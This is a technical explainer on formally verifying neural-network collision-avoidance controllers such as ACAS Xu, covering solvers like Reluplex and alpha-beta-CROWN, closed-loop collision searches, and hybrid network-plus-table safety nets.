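Even 10 million encounters leave gaps between the tested states. A solver covers these gaps for a single-decision property, which consists of a range for each input and a condition on the output. One of the standard ACAS Xu properties requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the aircraft. The property also restricts the angles to narrow ranges and both aircraft to high speeds. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input within these ranges for which the network does output "clear of conflict". If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

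A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let its input x lie between −1 and 5, and let its output y be a turn rate in degrees per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 3.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron in turn. Since x is at most 5, h₁ lies between 0 and 5, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The largest possible difference is 5 − 0, so y is at most 5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines h₁ = 5 with h₂ = 0. Those values can't occur together, since h₁ is 5 only when x is 5, and then h₂ is 2.

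**Splitting cases.** A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the solver has assumed one or the other for every neuron, the network is linear, and each case is easy to check:

| h₁ | h₂ | Range of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 3 | x, so at most 3 |
| active | active | 3 to 5 | x − (x − 3) = 3 |
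| inactive | active | none | impossible |

The property therefore holds. The solver could also have proved this by splitting only on h₂. If h₂ is inactive, x is at most 3, and interval bounds show that y is at most 3. If h₂ is active, x is at least 3, so h₁ must also be active and y is exactly 3. Good solvers avoid most of their work by finding a few neurons to split on that make further splits unnecessary.

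### Why exact checking is hard

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, each of which can be active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network once, and that a fast method for finding counterexamples would also give one for a huge class of other problems that have no known fast method.

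Their proof turns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results of all n clauses. The sum reaches n only if some input satisfies every clause, so a solver that can decide whether it does has solved the puzzle.

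One detail remains, because a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. An extra output x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input fixes this. It is zero only at 0 and at 1, so the property can require it to be zero. (The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step also accepts values in between, but the theorem is correct.)

The theorem means that an exact solver can't be expected to finish quickly on every network, so every practical result includes a time limit. It concerns only the worst case, and a particular network may still be easy to check.

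### Reluplex and its ten properties

Reluplex was the first solver to handle networks of this size. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a guess and repairs violations one at a time. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent with each other. It repairs these inconsistencies too, and splits a neuron into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it runs, which often shows that only one of the two cases is possible. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

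Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on most or all of the 45 networks and six on a single network each. Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 produced a counterexample and 5 timed out. All but one of the counterexamples violated the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later judged these acceptable because the networks are deliberately biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

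The remaining counterexample was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict", but for some input it output something else and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network. (Another remedy is to keep the table's entries for the states where the two disagree.)

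How hard a property was to prove depended strongly on the range of inputs it covered. The property about a close intruder straight ahead covers only about one part in 40 million of a network's input range, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied, in 11 minutes each on average. Reluplex could not decide whether one network ever outputs a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a property that covers that network's entire input range. Another proof for a single network took 50 hours. Because Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic, its proofs were not strictly guaranteed.

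Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev later applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a different collision-avoidance network, which Boeing had trained by reinforcement learning (summarised in Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away that is flying in the same direction, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. That counterexample is more worrying than most that Reluplex found, because an oncoming intruder leaves the least time to correct a wrong decision.

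### What current solvers can handle

The leading solver today is alpha-beta-CROWN. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it works. Instead of fixed limits, it bounds each neuron by straight lines, which preserve much of the connection between neurons that interval bounds lose. In the two-neuron example, the graph of h₁ lies below the line from (−1, 0) to (5, 5), so h₁ ≤ 5(x + 1)/6. The graph of h₂ lies above the line α(x − 3) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together these give

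y ≤ 5(x + 1)/6 − α(x − 3)

The solver adjusts α to get the tightest bound. At α = 5/6 the terms with x cancel, which leaves y ≤ 3.33, down from 5 with interval bounds. A single split at x = 3 then finishes the proof. For larger networks, the solver repeats this on smaller and smaller parts of the problem, and a graphics chip can process tens of thousands of these parts at once.

Its developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, a competition for such solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The competition still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, now as 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition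 (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the same kind of line bounds but never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples compared with the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics chip and on fewer sets of problems, but splitting clearly matters more for proofs than for finding counterexamples.

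The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the properties for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change. Much smaller image networks can be harder to verify. In a separate test on six of them, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each, and on the worst network it failed to decide 14%. One set of problems uses older networks, including some from ACAS Xu, rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same outputs.

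The solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and an early prototype 955 times because of a last-minute bug. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check when a solver reports that none exists. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to run at least two independently written solvers on any property that matters for safety.

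### Less than a second before the aircraft meet

Proving the property about a close intruder straight ahead does little to show that the network prevents collisions. The property applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than 0.93 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn that starts instantly moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The two aircraft will pass within 200 feet of each other horizontally whatever the network outputs. If they are also at the same altitude, a near-collision is certain, so these states lie outside the safe region.

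The proof is still useful, because a network that output "clear of conflict" in this situation would have a serious fault. Other properties rule out unnecessary turns when the intruder is far away. But all ten properties concern the network's output at a single instant, so proving them does not show whether the aircraft turned early enough to avoid the dangerous state, or whether its current turn will lead to a safe one.

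Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore consider it much more important to verify that the aircraft stay apart over time. That requires a model of how both aircraft move. The verification must also cover switches between networks, because each advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks is used next.

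## Aircraft collision avoidance: the same networks tested in flight sequences

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, tested whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart over whole flights, across the networks' full range of speeds and directions. Their assumptions all favour the networks: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and turns at exactly the advised rate, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They found near mid-air collisions that sensor noise, a slow pilot or an erratic intruder can't have caused, including one that would not have happened without the system.

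### Searching backwards from a collision

Most flights end harmlessly, so following every possible flight forwards would waste a lot of work. Bak and Tran start from the collisions instead and work out how the aircraft could have got there:

1. Round the inputs. Before the network runs, replace the positions, speeds and headings with the centre of the grid cell they fall in. The coarsest grid has a spacing of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs.
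2. Divide the collision states into pieces. Four squares cover all intruder positions within 500 ft. With 11 ranges of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 advisories and 2 cases for altitude (level flight or closing vertically), this makes 1,267,200 pieces.
3. For each piece, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. The advisory fixes the turn rate, so this calculation is exact.
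4. Run the network on every grid point that covers those earlier states, once for each possible previous advisory. Keep only the states for which the network outputs the advisory assumed in step 3.
5. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop when none remain, or when the aircraft are at least 60,760 ft apart. At that distance the networks are not yet active, so this is a legal starting state.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight towards each other at 200 and 1,000 ft/s, and a distance of 500 ft or less counts as a collision. If the last advisory before a collision was "clear of conflict", they were between 1,200 and 1,700 ft apart a second earlier. With distances rounded to a 500 ft grid, the network receives either 1,250 or 1,750 ft. If it outputs "clear of conflict" at 1,250 ft but a strong left turn at 1,750 ft, only distances from 1,200 to 1,500 ft remain possible. A second before that,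 they were between 2,400 and 2,700 ft apart. If the network kept outputting "clear of conflict", the backward search would reach a legal starting state after about 50 steps.

The search is sound for the rounded system, meaning that it never reports that system as safe when it isn't. Suppose a flight starts legally and ends in a collision. Its last state lies in one of the 1,267,200 pieces. The computed states include the flight's state one second earlier, and the search keeps it because the network output the advisory that leads from it to the last state. The same is true of every earlier state, so the search eventually reaches the start of the flight.

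A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one, whose networks receive unrounded inputs. Bak and Tran therefore pick a starting state from the middle of each set they find and simulate the original networks from there. If the aircraft collide, the failure is real, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the simulation. If they don't, Bak and Tran halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. The main idea of the proof is that if a whole neighbourhood of starting states receives the same advisories and ends in collisions, those collision states also fill some volume, so a fine enough grid has a piece entirely inside it.

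This kind of safety proof covers only the rounded system, because the original network could output something else between two grid points. One solution is to build the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though it would usually make control slightly worse. Their method runs the network without analysing its neurons, so it works for networks of any size and type. It also avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate a solver's proof.

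### Collisions under ideal conditions

The first search covered all speeds and usually found a real collision in less than a minute, on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran describe four collisions in detail:

| Own speed | Intruder speed | Altitude | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same | turned right as soon as the intruder was in range, and came within 309 ft |
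| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same | turned back into the intruder's path, and came within 254 ft |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | closing over 75 seconds | kept turning right, and was 498.5 ft away when the altitudes met |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | same | switched from a weak left to a strong right turn late in the flight |

Before the first collision, the aircraft had 56 seconds of warning. A strong right turn from the first alert would have kept it about 2,600 ft from the intruder's line of flight, but the network advised a weak right turn for the first 36 seconds. Bak and Tran suggest giving the networks a longer range so that the turn starts earlier, but the warning was already early enough and the problem was the network's poor advice.

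The second collision is the most worrying. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The two would have passed about 4,250 ft apart if the aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the network advised a right turn and kept the aircraft turning until it was back in the intruder's path.

The fourth collision probably happened because the network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder is directly behind, a tiny movement can change the angle from one end of this range to the other, even though the situation is practically the same. The advisory switched from left to right exactly when the angle jumped. The two aircraft flew at about 76 and 266 miles per hour, which are ordinary speeds for a drone and a small aircraft. The intruders in the other three collisions flew at 750 miles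 per hour or more.

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. With own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and a finer grid, the proof succeeded for the rounded system, covering 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the collision at 964.1 ft/s in the table, which counts as a collision by only 1.5 ft. The proved range has little practical use, because 1,000 ft/s is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises.

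Manzanas Lopez, Bak, Tran and colleagues had earlier proved that ten chosen encounters at equal altitude are safe, even when the starting position is uncertain by up to 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. Both results are correct, since the ten encounters cover a very small part of the possible starting states and the failures lie outside that part.

### What random testing misses

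Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulating flights from random starting states, under the same ideal conditions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for level flight and another 100 for aircraft closing vertically.

| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any collision, random testing | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
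| Highest own speed in any collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the level-flight collisions that random testing found, the aircraft flew at an average of 133 ft/s and the intruder at 998 ft/s. (The paper swaps the two aircraft in the sentence that introduces these figures.) No intruder in these collisions flew slower than 928 ft/s, so all 150 million level-flight simulations missed failures like the one with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

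With vertical closure, a tester who ran 1.5 million simulations would have a 93% chance of seeing no collision. In that case, the tester could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than two in a million random starts end in a collision. As with the sampled tests of learned safe regions, this bound is on the share of starting states, not the accident rate.

Simulation is still the basis for approving collision-avoidance systems. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) defines the main safety measure, the risk ratio, as the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. (This is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) For TCAS, the system on today's airliners, simulations give a ratio of about 1/8 if one aircraft carries it and about 1/62 if both do and both pilots comply. A system can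 have an excellent risk ratio and still cause some collisions, provided it prevents many more. The second collision in Bak and Tran's list is one that the avoidance system caused, and a risk ratio alone would not reveal it.

Collisions become much more frequent when the intruder turns. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million random starts at equal altitude for each type of intruder. About 8 ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with between 411 and 599 when it turned at a constant rate. Sheikhi and Bak judged that existing tools could not produce a full proof for the unrounded networks, even with a straight-flying intruder.

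### Horizontal CAS and Vertical CAS

A proof for the original, unrounded network is possible if the system is simple enough. The real ACAS Xu table isn't public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open imitations in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Horizontal CAS advises turns, and Vertical CAS advises climbs and descents.

Horizontal CAS has 40 networks, with half as many neurons per layer as the ACAS Xu networks. The two aircraft always fly at 200 and 185 ft/s, which leaves only three inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible inputs into 74.1 million cells and used a solver to find every advisory each network can output within each cell. They then worked forwards, starting with an intruder anywhere at the edge of the altitude countdown. At each step they marked all cells the intruder could reach under any of the possible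 advisories. The set of marked cells eventually stopped changing, and no cell marked at any step was closer than 1,046 ft to the aircraft. This proves that the networks avoid collisions indefinitely, provided that the turns are exact and the intruder flies straight.

The calculation took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s, and proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours. Their proof took less computation but is weaker, since it covers only the rounded system. The networks are safe at these two speeds once their inputs are rounded, but not over the full range of speeds, so a proof at fixed speeds can miss unsafe cases.

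The safety proof for Horizontal CAS failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly inexact turn rates. After they retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts, the new networks were provably safe with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but alerted more often. The proof also failed with a 5% error in the measured position, or with an intruder as fast as the aircraft itself. A failed proof doesn't always mean that a collision is possible, because the method overestimates where the intruder can be. With the position error, though, a real fault is plausible, because in many cells the networks could output either a strong left or a strong right turn, so they might keep reversing until the aircraft collide.

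Vertical CAS had a similar problem with slow pilots. Its networks were provably safe when the pilot responded at once, even if accelerations differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². With a delay of three seconds, collisions became possible. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot who is still following an earlier advisory climbs past the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds a few seconds late. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that allows only one reversal, and could then prove safety again. A safety proof can therefore depend on the assumption that advisories take effect instantly, but a simple rule outside the network can sometimes make that assumption unnecessary.

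### Bounding the probability of a collision

If the pilot and the intruder can accelerate in many ways, some combination will almost always lead to a collision, so a method that only checks whether a collision is possible would reject almost every system. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision, and they apply the method to Vertical CAS networks.

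As in the Horizontal CAS proof, a solver first finds all advisories that the network can output in each cell. Every cell that contains a collision state gets a risk of 1. For the other cells, the calculation works backwards in time:

risk(cell) = max over possible advisories of [ Σ over outcomes i of pᵢ × (highest risk among the cells that outcome i can lead to) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as the pilot accelerating upwards at a certain rate. Suppose the network may advise either a climb or a descent in some cell, and each has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells those outcomes can lead to have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 after a climb, the climb's risk is 0.031. If they have risks of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 after a descent, the descent's risk is 0.026. The cell gets the higher value, 0.031. Since the method always assumes the worst advisory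 and the worst next cell, it may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

Large cells make the limit far too high. In a test with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1, which is useless. Katz and colleagues then changed the method to split a cell when the risks of the possible next cells differed widely, and later also when the possible advisories carried different risks. With 12 million cells, the limit fell to 0.0268. Using the smallest cell size everywhere would have required 236 million cells.

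The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a collision is at most 0.0605. If both aircraft start in level flight, it is at most 0.0473. These limits are much higher than the rate of roughly 1.5 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters in the ACAS Xu simulations, but they are not directly comparable with it, because the 0.0605 limit applies to the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 ft below. The pilot model is also pessimistic, because the aircraft responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

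In the cases that Katz and colleagues plotted, the same calculation gave only slightly lower risks for the Vertical CAS table than for the networks. Random simulations of the networks also gave similar values. Most of the risk therefore seems to come from the encounters and the pilot model, and little from the networks' imitation of the table. The calculation also revealed an error in how the networks had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say would have been easy to overlook. Like other grid methods, it scales badly with the number of inputs. Vertical CAS networks have four inputs, and ACAS Xu networks have five.

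### Prototype networks and the standardised table

The collisions Bak and Tran found occurred with research networks trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. No aircraft relies on these networks for its safety. The standardised versions of ACAS X use the table itself, with additional rules at run time, and go through simulations, flight tests and a regulatory review. In their review, Katz and colleagues mention neural compression only as a direction that researchers have recently explored. Researchers still use the simplified systems as a test case, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

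Bak and Tran did not test the table, so their results don't show whether a collision comes from the table or from the network's imitation of it. The table might fail in some of the same encounters, since it makes collisions unlikely but doesn't rule them out. The switch from left to right in the fourth collision looks more like the network's fault, because the table can store the same costs for −180 and 180 degrees. Anyone with access to the table could find out by running the four encounters with it. The backward search should also work on a table, since it only needs an advisory for each grid point.

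A table has a simple structure, but its size can make it hard to prove safe directly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, report that the vertical ACAS X table has 29 million regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. They instead prove which advisories are safe in which states, meaning that the pilot can always follow the advisory in a way that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. One can then compare the table's advisories with the safe ones. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed, as Bak and Tran do, that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues drop that assumption but still limit how hard the intruder can accelerate, because no advisory can guarantee an escape from an intruder more manoeuvrable than the aircraft itself.

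## Keeping the table where the network disagrees with it

A network that imitates the ACAS Xu table gives the wrong advisory in some states, and anyone who has the table can find those states. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) use this in a hybrid design, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. The network selects the advisory wherever they have proved that it agrees with the table, and an extract of the table, which they call a safety net, selects it everywhere else.

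In this design the table is the requirement. It belongs to a standard that the aviation authorities recognise, so much of the case for the table also applies to a controller that always gives the table's advisory. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out this argument for certification. Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties checked with Reluplex insufficient for this purpose, because they have no explicit link to the standard and cover only some of the network's decisions.

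### Comparing network and table box by box

The table has entries only at grid points, but an aircraft can be in any state between them. Damour and colleagues therefore cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A box passes if

advisories the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at the corners

Suppose the table gives "weak left" at five corners of a box and "strong left" at the other three. The network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, but the box fails if the network gives "clear of conflict" at even one point. In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, and the network has to give it throughout the box.

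The procedure has four steps:

1. Check every box with DeepPoly, a fast method that computes bounds on the network's outputs. It either proves that the box passes or leaves it undecided.
2. Run the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet on the undecided boxes.
3. Store the boxes that fail, together with the table's entries for them.
4. In flight, look up whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's entries, and otherwise run the network.

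A box that the solvers can't decide in time can also go into the safety net. It takes up memory, but the aircraft still gets the table's advisory there.

Damour and colleagues did this for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, with speeds fixed at 438 ft/s for the aircraft and 414 ft/s for the intruder. That left three variables and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, while the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network. DeepPoly was quick where the advisories' scores are far apart. The hard boxes were mostly those where the system advises a turn.

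### Why overfitting helps

Engineers normally test a network on data it has not seen in training, because a network that has memorised its examples may do badly on new ones. Here the training examples are the whole table, with no other grid points to generalise to, so Damour and colleagues trained and tested on the same data and encouraged overfitting. The box check covers the states between the grid points.

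Accuracy was still lower at short range. Beyond 10,000 ft, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. Below 5,000 ft only 15% are, while 38% are strong left turns and 36% are strong right turns. Some costs also jump from 0 to 15,000 at these distances, which is hard for a network to fit. At very short range the costs of the different advisories are almost equal, so a tiny error changes which one is lowest. Some of these errors matter little, because at less than 500 ft with no vertical separation the near-collision has already happened.

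A network can be accurate overall and still make many errors in the states that matter. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the original 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it advises a turn. Part of the disagreement may be due to different versions of the table, since the networks were trained on an early prototype.

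### How large the safety net becomes

At fixed speeds, the position of a failed box takes 24 bytes to store, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners. The original networks' failed boxes take 974 kB, so about 40,600 boxes failed, or 13%. Damour and colleagues also trained two networks, one with the original shape and one whose layers shrink from 128 neurons to 16. They report that the failed boxes for these networks take 4.1 and 4.0 kB, or about 170 boxes each.

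Those two figures are probably too low. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites 162 kB and 39 kB from the same study, along with agreement rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. A grid point with a wrong advisory normally makes at least one of the surrounding boxes fail, so if these rates also hold at the fixed speeds, thousands of boxes must have failed.

Later results point the same way. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from an AI institute in Toulouse, gives the share of boxes that passed for networks trained in different ways, first at fixed speeds and then at all speeds:

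| Network | Passed at fixed speeds | Time | Passed at all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 5 days | no result | over a year |
| Trained on inputs altered to provoke errors | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Trained with a limit on how fast its outputs can change | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

Allowing all speeds multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues print this as 36,784.10⁶, with a French decimal comma, which is easy to misread as 36.8 billion. The checking time depended heavily on the training method, and the network with limited slopes was by far the quickest to check.

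Between 2.4 and 2.6 million boxes failed at all speeds. With five variables, each box takes 40 bytes, so storing their positions alone takes about 100 MB. That is just under the 120 MB that would fit on older avionics, but more than 30 times the size of all 45 networks. This figure also covers only aircraft with no vertical separation left.

Checking a single pair of speeds would not have been enough. Damour and colleagues chose their pair as the worst case in most situations, because slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. But in three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe, the aircraft with the avoidance system flew at 140 ft/s or less.

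### The safety nets of the German Aerospace Center

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses a simpler version without boxes or solvers. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, run the network on the grid points and store only those where it is wrong. They also created a file format for these hybrids of network and table, and a viewer that plots the networks' advisories for any two variables. Under the rules in DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, a network or a table must cover every allowed input, and the table must indicate which of the two is responsible for a given input.

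In 2026 the DLR group published complete safety nets for Horizontal CAS and Vertical CAS, the open systems of Julian and Kochenderfer. They first compared networks of different sizes and types, training each one five times. Three to five inner layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Networks trained only to select the advisory made far fewer errors than networks trained to reproduce the costs. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tested selection on only one network shape.

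| | Horizontal CAS | Vertical CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of all advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The hybrid gives the table's advisory at every grid point. In flight, the software first rounds the state to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives one in between. Rounding makes the guarantee much easier to obtain than with boxes, but it removes the main reason for having a network. A plain list with one advisory per grid point would behave identically and, as the last row shows, would be smaller than either safety net.

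*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* instead compares the totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, a much larger system. Most of the Vertical CAS safety net's size comes from an inefficient format that uses about 280 bytes per error. A compact format would reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB, which is still more than the 17.4 MiB needed for a list that packs two advisories into each byte.

The paper notes that these systems are much smaller than the real one. With the full range of speeds and distances, each of the 40 horizontal networks would have to cover about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. If the networks were still right at 99.65% of those points, the safety net would need 168 million entries. At 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory), they would take about 3.5 GB, roughly the size of the table the networks were meant to replace.

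### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables exactly, using binary decision diagrams. They write each state as 30 bits. A diagram tests these bits one at a time, and each result leads to either another test or an advisory. Where two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the tests. For one table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

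There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each has almost 90 million states. A table takes 944 MB if it stores all the costs and about 94 MB if it stores only the best advisory for each state. The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB together, and give the same advisory as the tables in every state. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds per decision on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

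For a single intruder in a known position, this is a better solution than a network with a safety net because it is exact, small, and needs no training. But the diagrams don't contain the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding them would make the diagrams much larger. A network, by contrast, can supply all five costs in very little memory.

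The hybrid designs don't yet make use of this advantage, because they check only the advisory. Since ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states, two controllers can agree in every single state and still disagree on the average. Suppose two states are equally likely:

| | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, table and network | 10 | 12 |
| State 2, table | 15 | 14 |
| State 2, network | 17 | 14 |
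| Average, table | 12.5 | 13 |
| Average, network | 13.5 | 13 |

The table and the network both rank left first in state 1 and right first in state 2, so they pass the check. When the costs are averaged over the two states, however, the table ranks left first and the network ranks right first. A hybrid for the real system would therefore have to compare the costs as well, and many more boxes would probably fail the check.

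### What agreement with the table is worth

A controller that copies the table also copies its faults, including the near-collisions it fails to prevent. It could also lose improvements that a network makes on the table, because the networks of Julian and colleagues sometimes avoided a collision by departing from it.

Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves. Six held wherever they applied, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. For example, after a weak turn the table sometimes advises a strong turn even though the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues had checked that property only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", where the table satisfies it. These failures show that the table doesn't always match experts' expectations, but not that it causes collisions, since an unnecessary turn can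 be harmless and the property may be too strict. A network's agreement with the table can't settle whether the table or the experts are right.

It also does not show that the aircraft stay apart over a whole flight. DLR's version of Horizontal CAS has both aircraft flying at 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof for their own networks failed when the intruder was as fast as the other aircraft. The table would need a closed-loop check of its own. Bak and Tran's backward search would suit DLR's software well because the software rounds every state.

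The rule Damour and colleagues use does not quite guarantee their claim that the hybrid gives exactly the same outputs as the table. If some corners of a box have the output "strong left" and others "strong right", the network may give either one anywhere in the box, and may switch between them several times as the aircraft crosses it. They also compared the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters, which could reveal such behaviour.

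Box-by-box checking works because the requirement is a finite table with five possible answers. Many reference controllers have no such table. An engineer can run an MPC optimiser at the corners of a box, but its action inside the box may differ from its action at every corner. The action is also usually a number, such as a valve setting, which a network will almost never match exactly. The check therefore has to allow some error, and the system has to stay safe despite that error.

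## A chemical reactor: designing the controller to tolerate the network's error

Alsmeier and colleagues decide in advance how far the network's action may differ from the reference controller's. They design an MPC that stays safe even if every action is off by that much. Then they calculate how densely the training data must cover the states to keep the network's error below that limit everywhere, including between the training points.

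The main example is a simulated stirred tank in which substances A and B react to form C, which then breaks down into D. The state is the four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre (mol/L), with a target of 0.25. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of A in the liquid flowing into the tank to between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L. The temperature is constant, so the controller doesn't have to prevent overheating.

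### The error as a disturbance

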